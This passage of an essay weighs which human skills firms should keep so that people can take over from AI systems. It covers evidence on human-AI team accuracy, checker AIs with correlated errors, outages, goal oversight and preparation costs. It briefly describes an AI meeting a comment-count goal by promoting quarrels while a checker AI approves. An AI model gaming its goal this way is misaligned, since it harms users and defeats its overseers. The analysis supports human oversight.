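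But these skills were unusually safe to lose. When a calculator breaks, its owner notices, can borrow another, and still knows which sum to enter and roughly how large the answer should be. *What Does the Credential Still Certify?* (2026) proposes a rule for education that would also suit operators. Students may use calculators in advanced mathematics, but a qualification can't certify an ability that they are free to delegate entirely. Similarly, a company that names an engineer as the person who will restore the feed can't let the AI do every restoration.

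### When a person makes the result worse

AI now outperforms experts at many tasks. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score roughly 65 per cent. According to the World Economic Forum article, the best GPT-4 result was 39 per cent when the test came out in 2023, and the leading model scores about 94 per cent in 2026. A supervisor who is right less often than the AI may add more errors than they remove.

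Experiments have found that giving people the final decision can reduce accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes one in which an AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people managed 55 per cent. When people made the final decision with the AI's advice, accuracy was 69 per cent, four points lower than the AI achieved alone. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

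A meta-analysis of 106 experiments compared people working with AI to each working alone, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). When the person was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).

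*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, uses AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers and again found that humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, but the result is close to the earlier one, and the two analyses share almost no studies.

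This result does not always hold. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an old model by then, outperformed the model working alone.

Poor experimental conditions may also explain some of the loss. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 tasks and no practice, and never told people whether their answers were right. Only ten papers gave such feedback. In experiments where the AI gave explanations, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone when there was feedback (g = 0.30, though the margin of error includes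 zero) and clearly fell short when there was none (g = −0.31). No experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

These replies only partly answer the objection. Where an AI is clearly better at a routine decision, a company should probably stop asking a person to approve each one. But the experiments measured how well people performed with a working AI, not what they could do after it had failed, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish any effect on skill retention. A company can therefore take people out of routine decisions and still pay to keep them able to take over.

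### Other AI systems as checkers and replacements

A company could also have a second AI check the first. The second AI can read every line of a log and will be the better choice for much routine checking. How much it helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the first AI makes one serious error in 1,000 decisions. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated and the checker misses one error in 100, one error gets through in every 100,000 decisions. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first AI and misses half its errors, one gets through in every 2,000. Vaccaro and colleagues, who had one AI audit the work of others, caution that models from different families may still make similar errors.

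The two systems can also stop at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that their providers identified no common cause. According to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (Monitor, 2026), a Slovenian news report, Claude took just under three hours to repair and ChatGPT a little over two. Many businesses can wait that long, but a hospital or a power grid may not be able to.

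An AI can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its reliability. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards. Within days, the State Department, the Treasury and other agencies had stopped. Daily Sabah reported in *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026) that they were switching to rivals such as OpenAI. In September an appeals court allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

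This episode gives some support for letting skills go, because the agencies replaced one AI with another instead of returning to unaided work. But somebody has to tell the replacement what to do and check its work. AccComp's change of accounting software went wrong because its managers didn't know everything the old program did. A company that plans to switch suppliers in an emergency can do without most manual skills, but it needs staff who can describe the job and recognise when the new system is doing it badly.

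### Who judges whether the goals are still right?

An AI can reliably pursue a goal that has stopped making sense. If the goal is to get more comments on a feed, an AI may achieve it by promoting quarrels, and a second AI that checks for more comments will approve the result. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) distinguishes delegating work from delegating its direction, which includes deciding the goal, the standard for success and when to stop. People can delegate nearly all the work and still control its direction, but they can also lose some of that control without delegating more work, for example by letting the AI frame the problem.

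Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that better alignment, meaning AI that more reliably does what people want, will make human oversight obsolete. They argue that this view relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that different users can want conflicting things. An AI could warn a company that its feed's target was causing quarrels, and might notice sooner than the staff. But the company would still have to decide how many quarrels a livelier feed is worth, and answer to users and regulators for that decision. Its managers therefore need to know what they give up by changing each setting, but they don't need to be able to tune the weights by hand.

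### What preparation is worth

Whether to prepare for a takeover is partly a matter of arithmetic:

yearly value = takeovers per year × hours saved × loss per hour

Suppose a company expects one takeover every four years. Prepared staff would restore the system in 4 hours and unprepared staff in 10, and each hour of downtime costs €200,000. Preparation saves €1.2 million per takeover, so it is worth up to €300,000 a year. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

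| Case | Years between takeovers | Hours to recover, prepared / unprepared | Loss per hour | Preparation is worth up to (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 4 / 10 | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Rarer failures | 20 | 4 / 10 | €200,000 | €60,000 |
| Larger losses | 4 | 4 / 10 | €2 million | €3 million |
| Unprepared staff can't recover, and outside help takes 100 hours | 4 | 4 / 100 | €200,000 | €4.8 million |
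| The same, with rarer failures | 20 | 4 / 100 | €200,000 | €960,000 |

Preparation can remain worthwhile as the AI gets more reliable, because unprepared staff who see fewer faults may need longer when they take over. If takeovers became half as frequent but unprepared staff needed 16 hours instead of 10, preparation would still be worth €300,000 a year.

The company must then compare this value with the cost. Suppose it has 20 engineers who each produce work worth €300,000 a year with AI. If all of them worked unaided one day in ten and lost 8 per cent of their output, as in the earlier example, the company would lose €480,000, which is more than the value in the starting case. If only five worked unaided that often, it would lose €120,000, which is worth paying if those five can restore the system in four hours.

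The hours saved are usually a guess, unless the company has timed prepared and unprepared staff in drills. An average is also misleading if one failure could bankrupt the company. In that case, the company may reasonably pay more than the amount the formula gives, as people do for insurance. And the formula includes only the company's own losses. If most of the harm falls on patients or users, a preparation budget that makes sense for the company may be far too small for everyone else, which is a reason for regulators to set a minimum.

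### Which skills to keep, and in whom

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that time spent checking a reliable part of a system is time taken from a fragile one. Practice time involves the same trade-off, so for each skill, a company can ask how soon it would need the skill if people had to take over from the AI, and how long the skill would take to find or rebuild. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) supports giving weight to rebuilding time. In its model, whether a population can return from dependence on AI depends on how quickly people relearn a skill, while how quickly they forget it affects how easily they become dependent.

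| Who keeps the skill | When this makes sense | Example from the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Every operator | The company would need it before a specialist could arrive | Noticing abnormal reports, knowing each lever's main tradeoff, stopping the AI and restoring safe settings |
| A few specialists | The company could wait an hour or two, but not the months it takes to learn | Tracing a fault through the models, filters and weights, or setting the weights by hand |
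| Nobody | Staff could relearn it in time, or another tool could do it and its errors would be obvious | Remembering the syntax of the settings file, or drawing the daily charts by hand |

Lin and colleagues suggest treating their threshold partly as a property of a team. That fits a division of labor in which every operator needs some verification and boundary awareness, while specialists could do most of the reconstruction. Operators still have to know enough to call the specialists in time and describe what they see.

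One specialist is too few, because that person may be asleep or, like AccComp's key user, may have left. If each specialist is available 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a company with three has a 99 per cent chance of reaching at least one.

A skill can also move between the rows. A company could safely stop maintaining the skill of setting weights manually while two suppliers offer an AI that does it well, but it might need specialists again if one supplier closed. It would have to decide that while someone still remembered enough to teach the others.
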